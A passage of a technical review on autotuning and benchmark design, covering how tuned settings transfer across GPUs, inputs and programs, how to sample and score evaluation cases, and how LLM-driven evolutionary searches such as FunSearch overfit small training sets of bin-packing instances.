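For matrix multiplication, the setting chosen for Nvidia ran at less than 10% of the best speed on AMD, while the one chosen for AMD reached 96% and 97% of the best speed on the two Nvidia cards. The AMD setting therefore worked well on both makes, but someone testing only on Nvidia cards could not have distinguished it from settings that run slowly on AMD.

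Lurati and colleagues found a setting for matrix multiplication and one for dedispersion that reached at least 85% on all four GPUs, but found none for convolution or hotspot. These figures don't extend to other shapes, since the matrix-multiplication runs, for example, used only 4096×4096 matrices. A poor sample of candidates could also badly distort a table. For convolution, the best setting was about 30 times as fast as the median one on the AMD cards, compared with about three times on Nvidia.

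A kernel's best setting often transfers better between cards from the same manufacturer, but not always. *Towards a Benchmarking Suite for Kernel Tuners* found that, across four Nvidia cards, the best setting for one card reached between 58.5% and 99.9% of the optimal speed on another. Transfers between cards from the same family generally kept the most speed. Ringlein and colleagues' attention kernel lost at least 20% of its speed when they swapped the best settings between an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI250. In the worst case it ran at 7% of the best speed, and some settings that worked on one card were invalid on the other.

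### Choosing for the program, the input or the chip

Sorensen, Pai and Donaldson (2019), in *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, measured how much speed a compiler gains from knowing more about where its code will run. They ran 17 graph applications, such as shortest-path search, on three input graphs and six GPUs from four manufacturers. The compiler could switch several optimizations on or off, which gave 95 combinations. For each degree of specialization, a statistical test decided which optimizations to enable. They compared the results with the best combination for each individual test:

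| Optimizations chosen for | Average slowdown against the best |
|---|---|
| No optimizations enabled | 1.50× |
| All tests together | 1.31× |
| Each application | 1.30× |
| Each input | 1.26× |
| Each GPU | 1.24× |
| Each GPU and application | 1.24× |
| Each GPU and input | 1.16× |
| Each application and input | 1.15× |

A 1.31× slowdown means reaching 0.76 of the best performance, and a 1.15× slowdown means reaching 0.87. Knowing the GPU alone was more useful than knowing the application or the input alone, but the most useful pair was application and input. A compiler could therefore get much of the benefit without tuning separately for each chip.

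Results varied widely around the averages. In 43% of the tests, no combination gave any speedup. On one Intel GPU, the largest speedup was 16.6× and the largest slowdown 22×, both on a road map of New York. The road map needs many more search steps than the other two graphs because its most distant points are 620 steps apart, compared with 13 and 18. Programs that launch a new kernel for each step can spend most of their time on launches, and one of the optimizations avoids this by keeping the loop on the GPU. The statistical test selected this optimization for every chip except the two from Nvidia, where launches already took little time.

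The candidate with the best average can also be the wrong choice. The combination with the highest average speedup, 1.18×, didn't speed up a single test on Nvidia's GTX 1080 and slowed down 16. Larger gains on other GPUs outweighed those slowdowns in the average. Sorensen and colleagues preferred a combination with a slightly lower average, 1.15×, which produced 13 speedups and 7 slowdowns on that card. It is therefore worth computing a separate mean for each machine in a table.

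### A thousand data sets per program

The main evidence that one choice can serve many inputs comes from ordinary compilers, which have dozens of flags that switch optimizations on or off. *Iterative optimization* is autotuning over combinations of these flags. Most studies had run a program repeatedly on the same data and assumed that the best combination would also suit other data.

*Evaluating iterative optimization across 1000 datasets* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2010) tested that assumption with 32 programs, 1,000 data sets for each, and 300 combinations of flags. For every program, at least one combination reached 86% or more of the best possible speedup across all data sets with Intel's compiler, and 83% or more with GCC, the GNU compiler. These figures are comparable with those for GPU kernels, because dividing one speedup by another with the same baseline gives the fraction of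 best.

Programs compiled with the robust combinations ran up to 1.71 times as fast as with the highest standard optimization level of Intel's compiler, and up to 2.23 times as fast as with GCC's. A user could tune one of these programs once and keep most of the benefit on new data.

Fursin, Cavazos and colleagues (2007) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *MiDataSets*, using 20 data sets per program. They found a compromise combination that was often within 5% of the best for most data sets. Some combinations varied considerably in speed from one data set to another, but the best ones varied little. Choosing a compromise from 200 combinations could take fewer than 20 iterations.

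Going from 20 data sets to 1,000 thus confirmed that a good compromise exists. The later figures of 86% and 83% are minimums that hold for every program, while the earlier "within 5%" describes most data sets, so they can't be compared directly. Larger collections are also more likely to contain unusual inputs. If a type of input makes up 1% of real use, 20 random data sets have an 82% chance of containing none of it, compared with less than 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 data sets.

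In the 2010 result, "best possible" can only mean the best of the 300 combinations that Chen and colleagues tried. Twenty on/off flags allow more than a million combinations, and if an untested one were much faster on some of the data sets, the fractions would fall. The best combination also differed from program to program, so the result applies to new data for a fixed program, not to a changed program or a new machine.

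Changing the program can change which flags are best. For *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems*, Huang, Mao and Li (2024) spent six months timing settings of the LLVM compiler, the Apache web server and the SQLite database. They made 86 million measurements, each averaged over ten runs. Their LLVM workloads were 12 different programs. For each pair of workloads on the same system, they compared the two lists of the fastest 1% of settings. Settings on both lists typically made up less than 3% of all the settings on at least one list. Unrelated lists would have an expected overlap of about 0.5%.

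When Huang and colleagues moved a top LLVM setting to another program, it dropped by 43 percentile points on average. The drop was 51 points for Apache, where the workloads differed only in the numbers of requests and simultaneous connections, and 13 points for SQLite.

### A lower rank is not always a slower program

Ranks can exaggerate or hide the problem, because a setting can drop thousands of places and lose hardly any speed if the settings above it are nearly tied. Lesoil, Acher and colleagues (2021), in *Input Sensitivity on the Performance of Configurable Systems*, measured both ranks and losses for eight widely used programs, including the video encoder x264, which they ran with 201 settings on 1,397 videos.

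The ranking of settings by encoding time was similar from video to video, but reusing another video's best setting still made encoding take 1.43 times as long on average. Rankings by bitrate, the amount of data per second of video, changed a lot and sometimes reversed, but reuse raised the bitrate by a factor of only 1.11 on average. Small changes near the top of a ranking cause large slowdowns when the top settings differ widely in speed.

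The reversals can be traced to x264's *mbtree* option, which, according to the encoder's documentation, can bring large savings on very flat content. Lesoil and colleagues found that it raised the bitrate of action videos, such as sports, but lowered it for high-resolution videos and for lectures with a still background. Someone who tuned x264 only on football matches would switch *mbtree* off and miss the savings on lectures.

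Three of the eight programs were stable: the compiler gcc, the image processor ImageMagick, and the compression tool xz. Reusing a setting for xz gave output as small as the best setting did. With a reused setting, poppler, a library for reading PDF files, took ten times as long as necessary to extract the images from one file. SQLite's rankings were unstable, but the median penalty for one of its queries was only 3%. Excluding SQLite, the average penalty across programs was a factor of 1.38, or a fraction of best of about 0.72.

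The stable result for gcc is hard to reconcile with what Huang and colleagues found for LLVM, since both studies used programs from the PolyBench benchmark suite. The results may differ because the studies tested different settings. Lesoil and colleagues sampled 80, while Huang and colleagues first removed options that had no significant effect and then tried 1.7 million combinations per program. If one or two options with large effects dominate a small sample, they can keep the ranking stable even when the effects of the other settings vary between programs.

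Sensitive programs often have only a few kinds of input. Lesoil and colleagues grouped inputs on which the settings ranked similarly. The x264 videos fell into four groups: action, large high-resolution videos, nearly still images, and ordinary videos. For poppler, the average penalty for reusing a setting was 49% across all inputs, but between 1% and 12% within each of four groups. For the JavaScript system Node.js, grouping reduced the penalty from 44% to between 7% and 14%. The columns of a table of fractions can be grouped the same way. If ten input sizes have nearly identical columns, one of them can represent the rest during the search, which leaves time for sizes that behave differently.

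### Why flags may carry over better than tile sizes

None of these studies compared compiler flags and tile sizes on the same programs and inputs, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. A plausible one is that most flags have general effects. For example, a flag that allows the compiler to inline functions applies to the whole program, and the compiler decides at each call whether inlining is likely to help. Those decisions will probably suit most data that passes through the same code.

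A fixed tile size may suit one matrix or GPU but not another. A matrix with 1,024 columns divides evenly into 16 tiles that are each 64 columns wide. A matrix with 65 columns needs two such tiles, which cover 128 columns, so almost half of the work is wasted if the kernel always computes whole tiles. A tile that just fits into the fast memory of one GPU may not fit into that of another, where the kernel will either fail to run or need a different setting.

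But flags are not always safe. The graph optimizations were on/off switches too, and the wrong ones slowed a program down by a factor of 22. An option seems to be risky when its benefit depends on a quantity that varies widely between cases. For the graph programs, that quantity was the number of search steps, and for mbtree it was probably how much the picture changes. The 1,000 data sets may have been easier because the quantities that affected the flags' benefit varied less, though the published result doesn't establish this.

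This suggests that a small table will be more informative if the tester first lists the quantities that each option's benefit could depend on, such as a matrix dimension, the number of loop iterations or the memory per core, and then includes cases near both ends of each quantity's real range. This matters more for code rewritten by an AI agent than for a set of compiler flags, because the agent can write block sizes and thresholds directly into the program.

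How much more work is needed depends on the slowdown that users can tolerate. If several candidates, including the winners of the single-case searches, stay above 0.9 everywhere, tuning on a few cases is probably safe. If only a candidate like B does well throughout, the search must include cases from across the whole range to find it. If even the best compromise has a fraction of 0.5 in some case, adding more cases to the search will not fix that by itself. The options are then to look for a new kind of candidate, narrow the range that the code is meant to handle, or ship more than one version.

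## Choosing the cases and combining them into a score

If each dimension of a matrix multiplication can be any integer from 1 to 8,192, there are about 550 billion possible shapes, and a search will measure perhaps a few dozen of them. Which shapes it measures and how it combines their timings into a score both affect which candidate wins.

### Drawing the sample

Whoever sets up the search should work in this order:

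1. Write down the valid inputs: every quantity that can vary, its range, and the constraints that connect the quantities.
2. Divide these inputs into strata, which are groups likely to favor the same candidates.
3. Draw cases at random within each stratum.
4. Set some cases aside as held-out cases before the search runs its first candidate.

Code can define the possible cases more precisely than a description can. *GPU Goldmines* (Sharma, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for tuning GPU kernels that run in a web browser through the WebGPU interface. Anyone who adds a kernel lists the possible array sizes and supplies a function that rejects impossible combinations, such as two matrices whose inner dimensions don't match. A separate function rejects kernel settings that exceed the device's limits. Keeping the two functions separate makes sense because invalid inputs should be excluded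 from the cases, while a setting that fails on a valid input is a bad candidate.

The list should also cover the software between the kernel and the chip. On an Nvidia RTX 5080, Sharma and colleagues tuned one kernel in Firefox, in Chrome with memory bounds checks, and in Chrome without them. A setting tuned in one of these environments reached, on average, only 70% of the best speed in the others.

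For the second step, dividing each matrix dimension into small, medium and large gives 27 strata. Any strata with nearly identical columns in a table of fractions can share cases.

A search set can include a larger share of rare inputs than real use does, so that code that handles them scores better. The held-out set should contain each kind of input in the same proportion as real use, because it is meant to predict what users will get. Splitting by source is also safer than splitting by individual case. If one customer's log contains 500 nearly identical requests, a random split puts about half of them on each side, and the held-out half tests almost nothing new.

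### What each way of sampling misses

Recorded production inputs are the obvious cases to start with. *Waypoint* (2026), which models the speed of matrix multiplication on CPUs, used OpenEvolve to find quick rules for choosing tile sizes. It scored the rules on shapes that current language models use. Sharma and colleagues took their sizes from two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They suggest using exact sizes when tuning for a specific model and representative sizes when tuning a general library.

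A recording leaves out whatever users haven't done yet. *Input-Aware Auto-Tuning of Compute-Bound HPC Kernels* (2018) points out that the best tile sizes depend on inputs that may not be known in advance. A workload can also change. Sharma and colleagues report that ONNX Runtime, a program for running AI models, has browser kernels that were tuned for long texts, and that this tuning transfers poorly to the short prompts typical of chat.

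Sampling from the whole valid range avoids this dependence on the past, but the sampling distribution determines how often small shapes are tested. Uniform sampling gives every integer the same chance. If each dimension is drawn from between 128 and 8,192, eight ninths of the draws are above 1,024, and only one shape in 729 has all three dimensions below it. Logarithmic sampling gives each doubling the same chance, so one shape in eight has all three dimensions below 1,024.

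*Stream-K* (2023) used logarithmic sampling to draw 32,824 shapes from that range. Its kernel gives each GPU core an equal share of the arithmetic instead of a number of whole tiles. With 16-bit inputs, it averaged 1.13 times the speed of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library, and ranged from 0.64 to 6.74 times depending on the shape. It was slower mainly on small shapes that need little arithmetic per byte of data. A uniform sample would have contained few of these, so the average would probably have been higher.

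Even a logarithmic sample covers only the stated range. The *Stream-K* range starts at 128, but Sharma and colleagues found that the best settings differed most between GPUs when the first matrix had 32 or 64 rows, as happens with short prompts.

Random sampling also rarely picks round numbers. Every weight matrix that Sharma and colleagues took from the two models has both dimensions divisible by 64, which happens with two random integers only about once in 4,096 draws. Tuning a kernel on random sizes could therefore optimize it largely for partly filled tiles, which these matrices never produce along those dimensions if the tile width divides 64.

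Space-filling designs spread the cases more evenly than random draws do. A common one, the Latin hypercube, divides the range of each quantity into as many slices as there are cases and uses every slice exactly once. Ten independent random draws would leave about 35% of ten equal slices empty. Even spacing helps when only a few cases can be tested and speed changes gradually with size, but it doesn't help find sudden drops in speed between neighboring sizes, which a well-spread sample can easily miss.

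Boundary cases are included to catch those drops. In an example from *GPU Load Balancing* (2022), a 384×384 result divides into nine tiles of 128×128. On a GPU with four cores, the ninth tile needs a third round in which three cores are idle, so the kernel can't exceed 75% of the chip's rated speed. Adding one row and one column would make 16 tiles, which take four rounds. A kernel that always computes whole tiles would then take a third longer to produce 0.5% more output.

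Useful boundary values include 1, which turns a matrix into a vector, and primes such as 1,021, which no tile size divides evenly. Another is 257, which is one more than a multiple of every power-of-two tile size up to 256. But boundary cases aren't chosen by how often they occur, so averaging them with ordinary cases can give a 1×1 matrix the same weight as a shape that accounts for half of all calls. Most boundary cases work better as pass-or-fail tests with a limit on the acceptable slowdown.

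A reasonable search set for a library would take most of its cases from recordings, add a logarithmic sample of sizes missing from the recordings, and keep the boundary cases separate. Sizes beyond the stated range belong in an extrapolation test.

### Few, mixed or unlike the real thing

*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* gives training instances that are unlike the test instances as a third cause of over-tuning, besides small and mixed training sets. Its examples involve tuning programs that solve SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. For each benchmark, it compares the candidates' ranking on the training instances with their ranking on the test instances. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

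The correlation was 0.99 for a solver called Clasp on a puzzle called N-Rooks, with 484 training and 351 test instances, so an improvement on the training instances was almost certain to carry over to the test instances. It was 0.15 for another solver, Lingeling, on the mix of industrial problems mentioned earlier, which kept its hard instances for testing. Tuning made Lingeling faster on that benchmark's training set but not on its test set.

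The third example is more worrying because all its instances came from one family and looked alike, yet tuning Clasp on them made it slower even on the training set. The search can replace its current best candidate before the new one has run on every training instance, so it can promote a worse candidate that happens to do well on the instances tried so far. With twice as many searches and five times the budget, the training result improved slightly, but the test result still didn't. A common origin is therefore weak evidence that cases are similar. The rank correlation between two halves of the training set would be a quick check.

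Randomized solvers can also be over-tuned to their random seeds, so the seed is part of the evaluation case. The paper tuned a solver on one instance and tested it on the same instance with 1,000 new seeds. Tuning with a single seed gave the best training score but did badly on the new seeds, while tuning with 10 or 100 seeds was slower but did better on them.

The paper suggests as a rule of thumb that 50 similar instances may be enough, but that a mixed set needs at least 300 and preferably more than 1,000. It also suggests choosing the instances and time limit so that the starting program can solve about three quarters of the instances.

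An earlier experiment shows why one number can't suit every problem. In *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs*, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2009) ran the default candidate and 999 random ones on each of six combinations of solver and benchmark. They then simulated searches that picked the best candidate on a small training set, and tested that candidate on other instances.

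On one benchmark of hardware-verification problems, a single training instance was the best choice for very short searches, because it left time to try more candidates. For the optimizer CPLEX on a mix of problem types, 70 training instances were too few. The candidate that did best on them was worse than the default on test instances, although one of the 1,000 candidates beat the default by 27% on the full set. The number of instances needed depended on whether the candidates ranked similarly from instance to instance. When they did, ten instances often worked well.

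Some instances were useless for choosing between candidates. On the hardware-verification benchmark, more than 35% of the instances were too hard for any candidate to solve within the 300-second limit, and about another 10% were so easy that every candidate solved them almost instantly. Each run on the hard ones also took the full 300 seconds.

### Letting the search pick its next case

A search can also decide as it goes which case to run next. Anastacio, Matricon and Hoos (2026), in *Instance Selection Methods in Automated Algorithm Configuration*, tested this on pairs of solver settings that earlier runs had failed to separate. A model trained on those runs predicted how long known settings would take on each unused instance. One of their methods then gave every instance the score

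variance of its running times across settings / mean of its running times,

and ran the highest-scoring instance next. A high variance suggests that the instance will separate the two settings, and dividing by the mean favors instances that are cheap to run. The comparison ended when a statistical test could tell the settings apart, or after ten instances.

The best methods reached a decision 5 to 3,000 times faster than random selection on five of six benchmarks. On one typical benchmark, the median time fell from 4,138 to 342 seconds. The largest speedups were on a benchmark whose running times ranged from milliseconds to the 300-second limit, so a randomly chosen case could waste minutes. On the sixth benchmark, neural network verification, the variance method took about 40% longer than random selection.

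These comparisons used random settings, which differ more from one another than the good settings that compete late in a search. Anastacio and colleagues therefore built instance selection into SMAC, an established tuning program, and tried nine combinations of methods on five tuning problems. On two of the five, the best combination nearly doubled SMAC's improvement over the default. The result on one of these looks reliable, since seven of the nine combinations beat ordinary SMAC, but on the other only one did, which could easily be luck. On a third problem, all nine did worse than ordinary SMAC. They found no way to predict which problems would benefit.

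They also found that stopping comparisons early usually hurt results when done without instance selection. They suspect overfitting, because candidates often ran on fewer instances. The scoring formula has another weakness for code tuning. It divides by running time, so it ranks large inputs last, although these often reveal a bad algorithm. Selected cases are also unsuitable as held-out cases, because a sample of inputs on which candidates disagree doesn't represent real use.

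### Processor designs on unseen workloads

In *Agentic Architect*, Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve parts of a simulated processor, including the rule that decides which data to discard when a cache is full. The evaluation cases were traces, which are recordings of the instructions a program executed. For training, the researchers picked 58 traces with a wide range of cache-miss rates from four benchmark suites. They held out the other 155, including all 45 from a fifth suite, recorded at Google.

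The standard rule, LRU, discards the data that has gone unused for longest. The table shows speedups over LRU on a single core for a strong published rule called Mockingjay and two evolved ones:

| Rule | Training traces | Held-out traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mockingjay | 1.059 | 1.017 |
| Evolved from Mockingjay | 1.060 | 1.024 |
| Evolved from LRU | 1.049 | 1.040 |

The rule evolved from LRU came last on the training traces but first on the held-out ones because of the Google traces, where it was only 1.3% slower than LRU and Mockingjay was 9.5% slower. On all the other traces, Mockingjay was still ahead, by 1.064 to 1.057. Held-out traces from the four familiar suites would not have revealed the problem, so this is a strong argument for holding out a whole source.

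Other designs held up better. The evolved prefetchers, which load data before a program requests it, increased their lead over published designs on the held-out traces. An evolved branch predictor went from 0.12% ahead of a predictor of similar size to 0.7% behind it. Kypriotis and colleagues didn't compare searches with different training sets, so the study can't show how much a better training set would have helped.

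Shortening the cases can also mislead a search. To save time, Kypriotis and colleagues simulated 200 million instructions per trace during the search, but a billion in the final evaluation. They dropped one trace from training because the choice of rule affected its speed only in the short simulation.

### How many held-out cases are enough

Suppose the new version does worse than the old one on a fraction p of real inputs. The chance that n random held-out cases show no regression is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the *zero-failure rule*: if all n cases are clean, the 95% upper limit on the regression rate is

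1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Held-out cases, all clean | Upper limit on the regression rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 20 cases, 3/n approximates the limit well. Five cases without a regression are compatible with a version that is worse on almost half of all inputs. A single regression among 60 cases raises the limit from about 5% to 7.7%.

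The tester must decide beforehand what counts as a regression, for example a slowdown of more than 5%, and the threshold must exceed the timing noise. The rule bounds how often regressions occur, not how bad they are, and it applies only to the population the cases came from. Sixty cases spread evenly over six strata give a bound of about 5% for an even mix of the strata, but 26% for any single stratum, which has only ten cases.

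The rule fails once the held-out cases have influenced the selection. Suppose 20 candidates each have a regression rate of 5%. Any one of them has a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 cases, but if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 61%. A pass would then be weak evidence that the chosen candidate has a low regression rate. For K candidates fixed in advance, replacing 0.05 with 0.05/K corrects the formula, and with 20 candidates and 60 cases the limit becomes 9.5%.

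The same problem arises when a programmer fixes a regression and reruns the same cases, or when someone prefers the cache rule evolved from LRU because of its held-out score. Either way, testing the next claim requires fresh cases. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* recommends using the training set to pick the winner of several searches, then running only that winner on the test set.

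### Turning many timings into one score

All candidates should run on the same cases, whatever the scoring rule. *ParamILS* (2014) describes another tuning program, which compares two candidates only on identical instances and random seeds, so that neither can win by getting easier ones.

A failed run also needs a score. A search that minimizes running time and ignores failures can choose a program that crashes quickly. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* describes a 2012 search that seemed to produce a record-breaking SAT solver, until a check showed that the solver reported some solvable formulas as unsolvable. Solver researchers often use a penalized average that counts a timeout as ten times the time limit.

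The choice of rule can decide the winner even when every run succeeds. In this invented example, the fastest known times for a short, a medium and a long case are 1, 10 and 1,000 milliseconds. On a typical day, users run the short case 10,000 times, the medium one 3,000 times and the long one once. The first three columns of numbers are fractions of best:

| Candidate | Short | Medium | Long | Total time, one run each | Geometric mean | Worst case | Time per day |
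|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | **1.02 s** | 0.63 | 0.5 | 81 s |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.68 s | **0.78** | 0.6 | 49 s |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.44 s | 0.70 | **0.7** | 59 s |
| D | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.34 s | 0.65 | 0.3 | **44 s** |

Each rule picks a different candidate.

*Total time* ranks A first, even though A is half as fast as possible on two of the three cases. The long case takes up nearly all of the total, so the others hardly count. Hutter and colleagues note that the hardest instances often dominate a mean running time in the same way. Total time is the right score for a batch job that runs exactly these inputs, once each.

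The *geometric mean* of the fractions f₁ to fₙ is (f₁ · … · fₙ)^(1/n). Doubling the speed on one case exactly offsets halving it on another, however long the cases take. Kypriotis and colleagues scored cache rules with a geometric mean so that every trace's relative gain would count equally. If the best known speed for a case turns out to be too low, correcting it changes every candidate's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The geometric mean is therefore a sensible default for a library whose users' workloads are unknown. However, it doesn't correspond to any amount of time or money, and it can be high even when one case is very slow.

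The *worst case* is the lowest fraction. It is the right score when one slow case does serious harm, such as missing a deadline, or when each user has only one kind of input or machine and gains nothing from other users' good results. But a single noisy timing or odd input can decide the winner.

*Frequency-weighted cost* multiplies the time for each case by how often that case occurs. It suits a company that runs its own service, has good logs and pays for the machine time. If the sample over-represents a stratum, the weights must correct for that. For example, if long inputs make up half the sample but a tenth of real calls, each long case gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each short one 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The rule can give rare inputs far too little weight, as it does with D, and it becomes misleading when the workload changes.

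### Average or worst case on four GPUs

Sharma and colleagues measured what it costs to protect the worst case. They ran every valid setting of a matrix-multiplication kernel, 1,737 in all, on GPUs from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple, using 12 matrix sizes from Llama 3.2. First they moved each GPU's best setting to the other GPUs. Then, for each size, they chose one setting for all four GPUs, either by its lowest fraction of best or by its average:

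| Rows in the first matrix | Moved from another GPU | Chosen for the worst case | Chosen for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72% | 83% | 87% |
| 64 | 68% | 83% | 86% |
| 4,096 | 89% | 96% | 97% |
| All sizes | 77% | 88% | 90% |
| Lowest single result | 40% | 70% | 60% |

Both rules did much better than tuning on one GPU. Choosing for the worst case lowered average speed by two percentage points but raised the worst-case speed from 60% to 70%. The two rules picked the same setting for six of the 12 sizes. A website can't choose its visitors' GPUs, so if its kernel doesn't check which GPU it is running on, the better worst case seems worth the small loss in average speed.

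These percentages come from the same GPUs and sizes that Sharma and colleagues used to choose the settings, so they are probably too high for new GPUs or sizes. They also tested 15 unseen sizes from Qwen3. For each one, they reused the setting with the best average for the nearest known size, measuring distance on a logarithmic scale. This kept 84% of the best speed, compared with 90% on the known sizes. They didn't repeat this test with an unseen GPU.

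The rules can also be combined. Developers of a service with good logs could minimize its frequency-weighted running time and reject any candidate that falls below 0.7 of the best speed in any stratum. In the invented example, this would rule out A, B and D, leaving C. With a threshold of 0.6, B would be chosen. It takes five more seconds per day than D but runs the long case twice as fast.

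## Running an AI agent's search without fitting it to the cases

Bin packing provides the best-documented example of an AI search fitting its evaluation cases. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. Two simple rules have existed for decades: First Fit puts each item in the earliest opened bin that has room for it, and Best Fit puts it in the fullest bin that has room.

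*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) describes AI systems that evolved replacement bin-packing rules on very few cases. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, scored some rules on 20 generated instances of 120 items each, with item sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. It scored others on five instances of 5,000 items each, with bins that hold 100 and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, here a hump-shaped curve that peaks near 40. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a later system whose language model writes each rule both as an idea in plain language and as code, used the same five Weibull instances.

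### Evolved rules on unfamiliar items

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five evolved rules and five hand-made ones on 6,064 instances from 12 independent data sets. For each rule, they measured how far the number of bins it used exceeded a lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity.

The evolved rules beat Best Fit on the kind of instance they were evolved on. With 5,000 Weibull items, Best Fit used 4.14% more bins than the lower bound, FunSearch's Weibull rule 0.69% more and EoH's main rule 0.75% more. On the independent data sets, however, Best Fit came first of the ten rules, with an average excess of 5.85%. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last with an average excess of 113%, more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. EoH's main rule came eighth according to the paper's conclusion, but another passage ranks one of FunSearch's two rules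 for uniform sizes eighth. A second EoH rule, evolved as code only, came fourth overall and first on the one data set with Weibull sizes.

FunSearch's other uniform rule generalized well and came second. If a bin would have 7 units or less left after taking the item, the rule uses that bin. Otherwise, it takes the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. Many of the independent data sets have bins that hold thousands of units, so a gap between 7 and 21 units is rare, and the rule behaves almost like First Fit. It probably generalizes because it becomes nearly the same as an old, reliable rule outside the range it evolved on.

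A test on new instances from a familiar source could have ranked the rules wrongly. Sim and colleagues also generated 900 instances with item sizes between 20 and 100, the same range as in the uniform training set. On the instances built for other rules to win, FunSearch's weaker uniform rule came within 1% of the winner 28% of the time, more often than any other rule, compared with 12% for Best Fit. On the independent data sets, Best Fit came within 1% of the winner 40% of the time, compared with 27% for the FunSearch rule.

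Someone whose items really follow the Weibull distribution would still save bins by using FunSearch's specialized rule.

### Two thresholds instead of an evolved rule

Herrmann and Pallez wanted to know why the evolved rules worked. FunSearch's Weibull rule was hard to read because it subtracts the adjacent bin's score from each bin's score. They found the pattern only by comparing the rule's choices with those of simpler rules, item by item. The rule fills a bin exactly if it can. Otherwise, it usually leaves a gap of at least about 20, even if that means opening a new bin.

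This makes sense when almost no item is smaller than 20, because a gap of 15 will then stay empty. It is better to leave a larger gap and wait for an item that fills it. Herrmann and Pallez turned the idea into a family of rules with two adjustable thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave a gap of at most a in some bin, use the bin with the smallest gap.
2. Otherwise, apply a classic rule such as First Fit to the bins where the gap would be at least b.
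3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

With a = 5 and b = 24, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins on average than FunSearch's best uniform rule, on that rule's own distribution. A version for Weibull sizes beat FunSearch's rule by 0.12% and EoH's by 0.15%. The margins are small, but tuning both thresholds took minutes on a laptop, while a FunSearch experiment costs an estimated $800 to $1,400.

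The thresholds are no more universal than the evolved rules, and Herrmann and Pallez chose them separately for each distribution. If all the items are tiny, a rule with b = 24 and bins of 150 stops filling each bin at about 126, so it uses up to 19% more bins than necessary. It also does badly when there are few items, since the larger gaps may never fill. But anyone can see which two numbers to change and why. Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs.

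### Late gains from adjusted constants

An agent can spend much of its search making the same kind of edit. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs, each lasting 100 rounds, of four open-source systems on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems. Changing numeric constants was the most common type of edit, but replacing an algorithm, making code more efficient or adding a library was more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier. One run changed a constant from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value within five rounds, and later deleted and restored it again.

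To find out how much of the progress came from constants, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs. A language model picked up to eight constants in each program and a range for each constant. An ordinary tuner then tried 24 settings, eight at random and 16 chosen by a statistical model of the earlier results. The tuner improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the tuned program with the best one from the complete run, the tuned program did at least as well. On one task, spreading points out inside a triangle, the run ended with a score of 0.521, but tuning a program from the middle of it gave 0.886.

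All these comparisons come from mathematical tasks, where fitting the score is harmless. For example, a better arrangement of points remains better however lucky the search was. A kernel or a packing rule must also work on inputs it wasn't scored on. Many small changes to its constants produce many nearly equal candidates, and the winner's lead over the others is then mostly luck. Pelleriti and colleagues didn't test whether late edits cause over-tuning, but this is a good reason to suspect that they do.

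It may therefore be better to stop the agent once its gains come only from changing constants, and use the remaining runs for an ordinary tuner that tests each setting on more cases. Testing 100 more candidates on five cases takes 500 runs, while testing 24 settings on 20 cases takes 480. In the earlier example of equally good candidates, the switch would reduce the expected inflation from 11.2 points to about 4.4. Stopping the agent also ends its calls to the language model.

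The extra cases matter because ordinary tuning can also make a rule worse. Sim and colleagues retuned the constants of FunSearch's best uniform rule with 5,000 evaluations on five new instances from its own distribution. On the familiar data set with the most items, the rule's excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, worse than Best Fit's 4.94%. The tuner may have fitted the constants to the five instances or missed the good values. It may also be that the rule's advantage over Best Fit appears only with many items, and that the tuning instances had too few to show it.

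Each contest problem has a public score, which guided the search, and a private score, so comparing the two gives direct evidence of over-tuning. Of 30 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues scored both ways, nine improved on the public score but got worse on the private one. Six of the nine lost fewer than 70 rating points, but the largest loss was 1,995. On one problem, the systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, but OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

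### What the agent should see

One option is to hide the cases from the agent and return only a score. The agent then can't write the test inputs into its code, but it also can't tell why a program failed. The search can still fit the hidden cases. FunSearch gave its language model the code of earlier rules, not lists of items, and most of its rules still specialized because the search kept whatever scored best on the training instances.

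Showing the agent a sample of cases helps it diagnose problems. GEPA, one of the systems Pelleriti and colleagues studied, gives the language model detailed results from a small batch of cases along with the code. But the agent may fit its code to the cases it sees, as happened when Bertran and colleagues deliberately provoked overfitting. Cases the agent can read should therefore not count toward the score, unless a proof covers every valid input.

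The third option is to describe the valid inputs, including how often each kind occurs and what may change after release. Cheng and colleagues recommend a structured prompt that covers the problem, the criteria for judging a solution, and background such as the available functions. They found that vague prompts were a major cause of failed programs. With a description, the agent can also add a check for inputs outside the stated range. But the result can only be as general as the description. If FunSearch's prompt had specified sizes from 20 to 100, a threshold of 21 would have been a reasonable choice.

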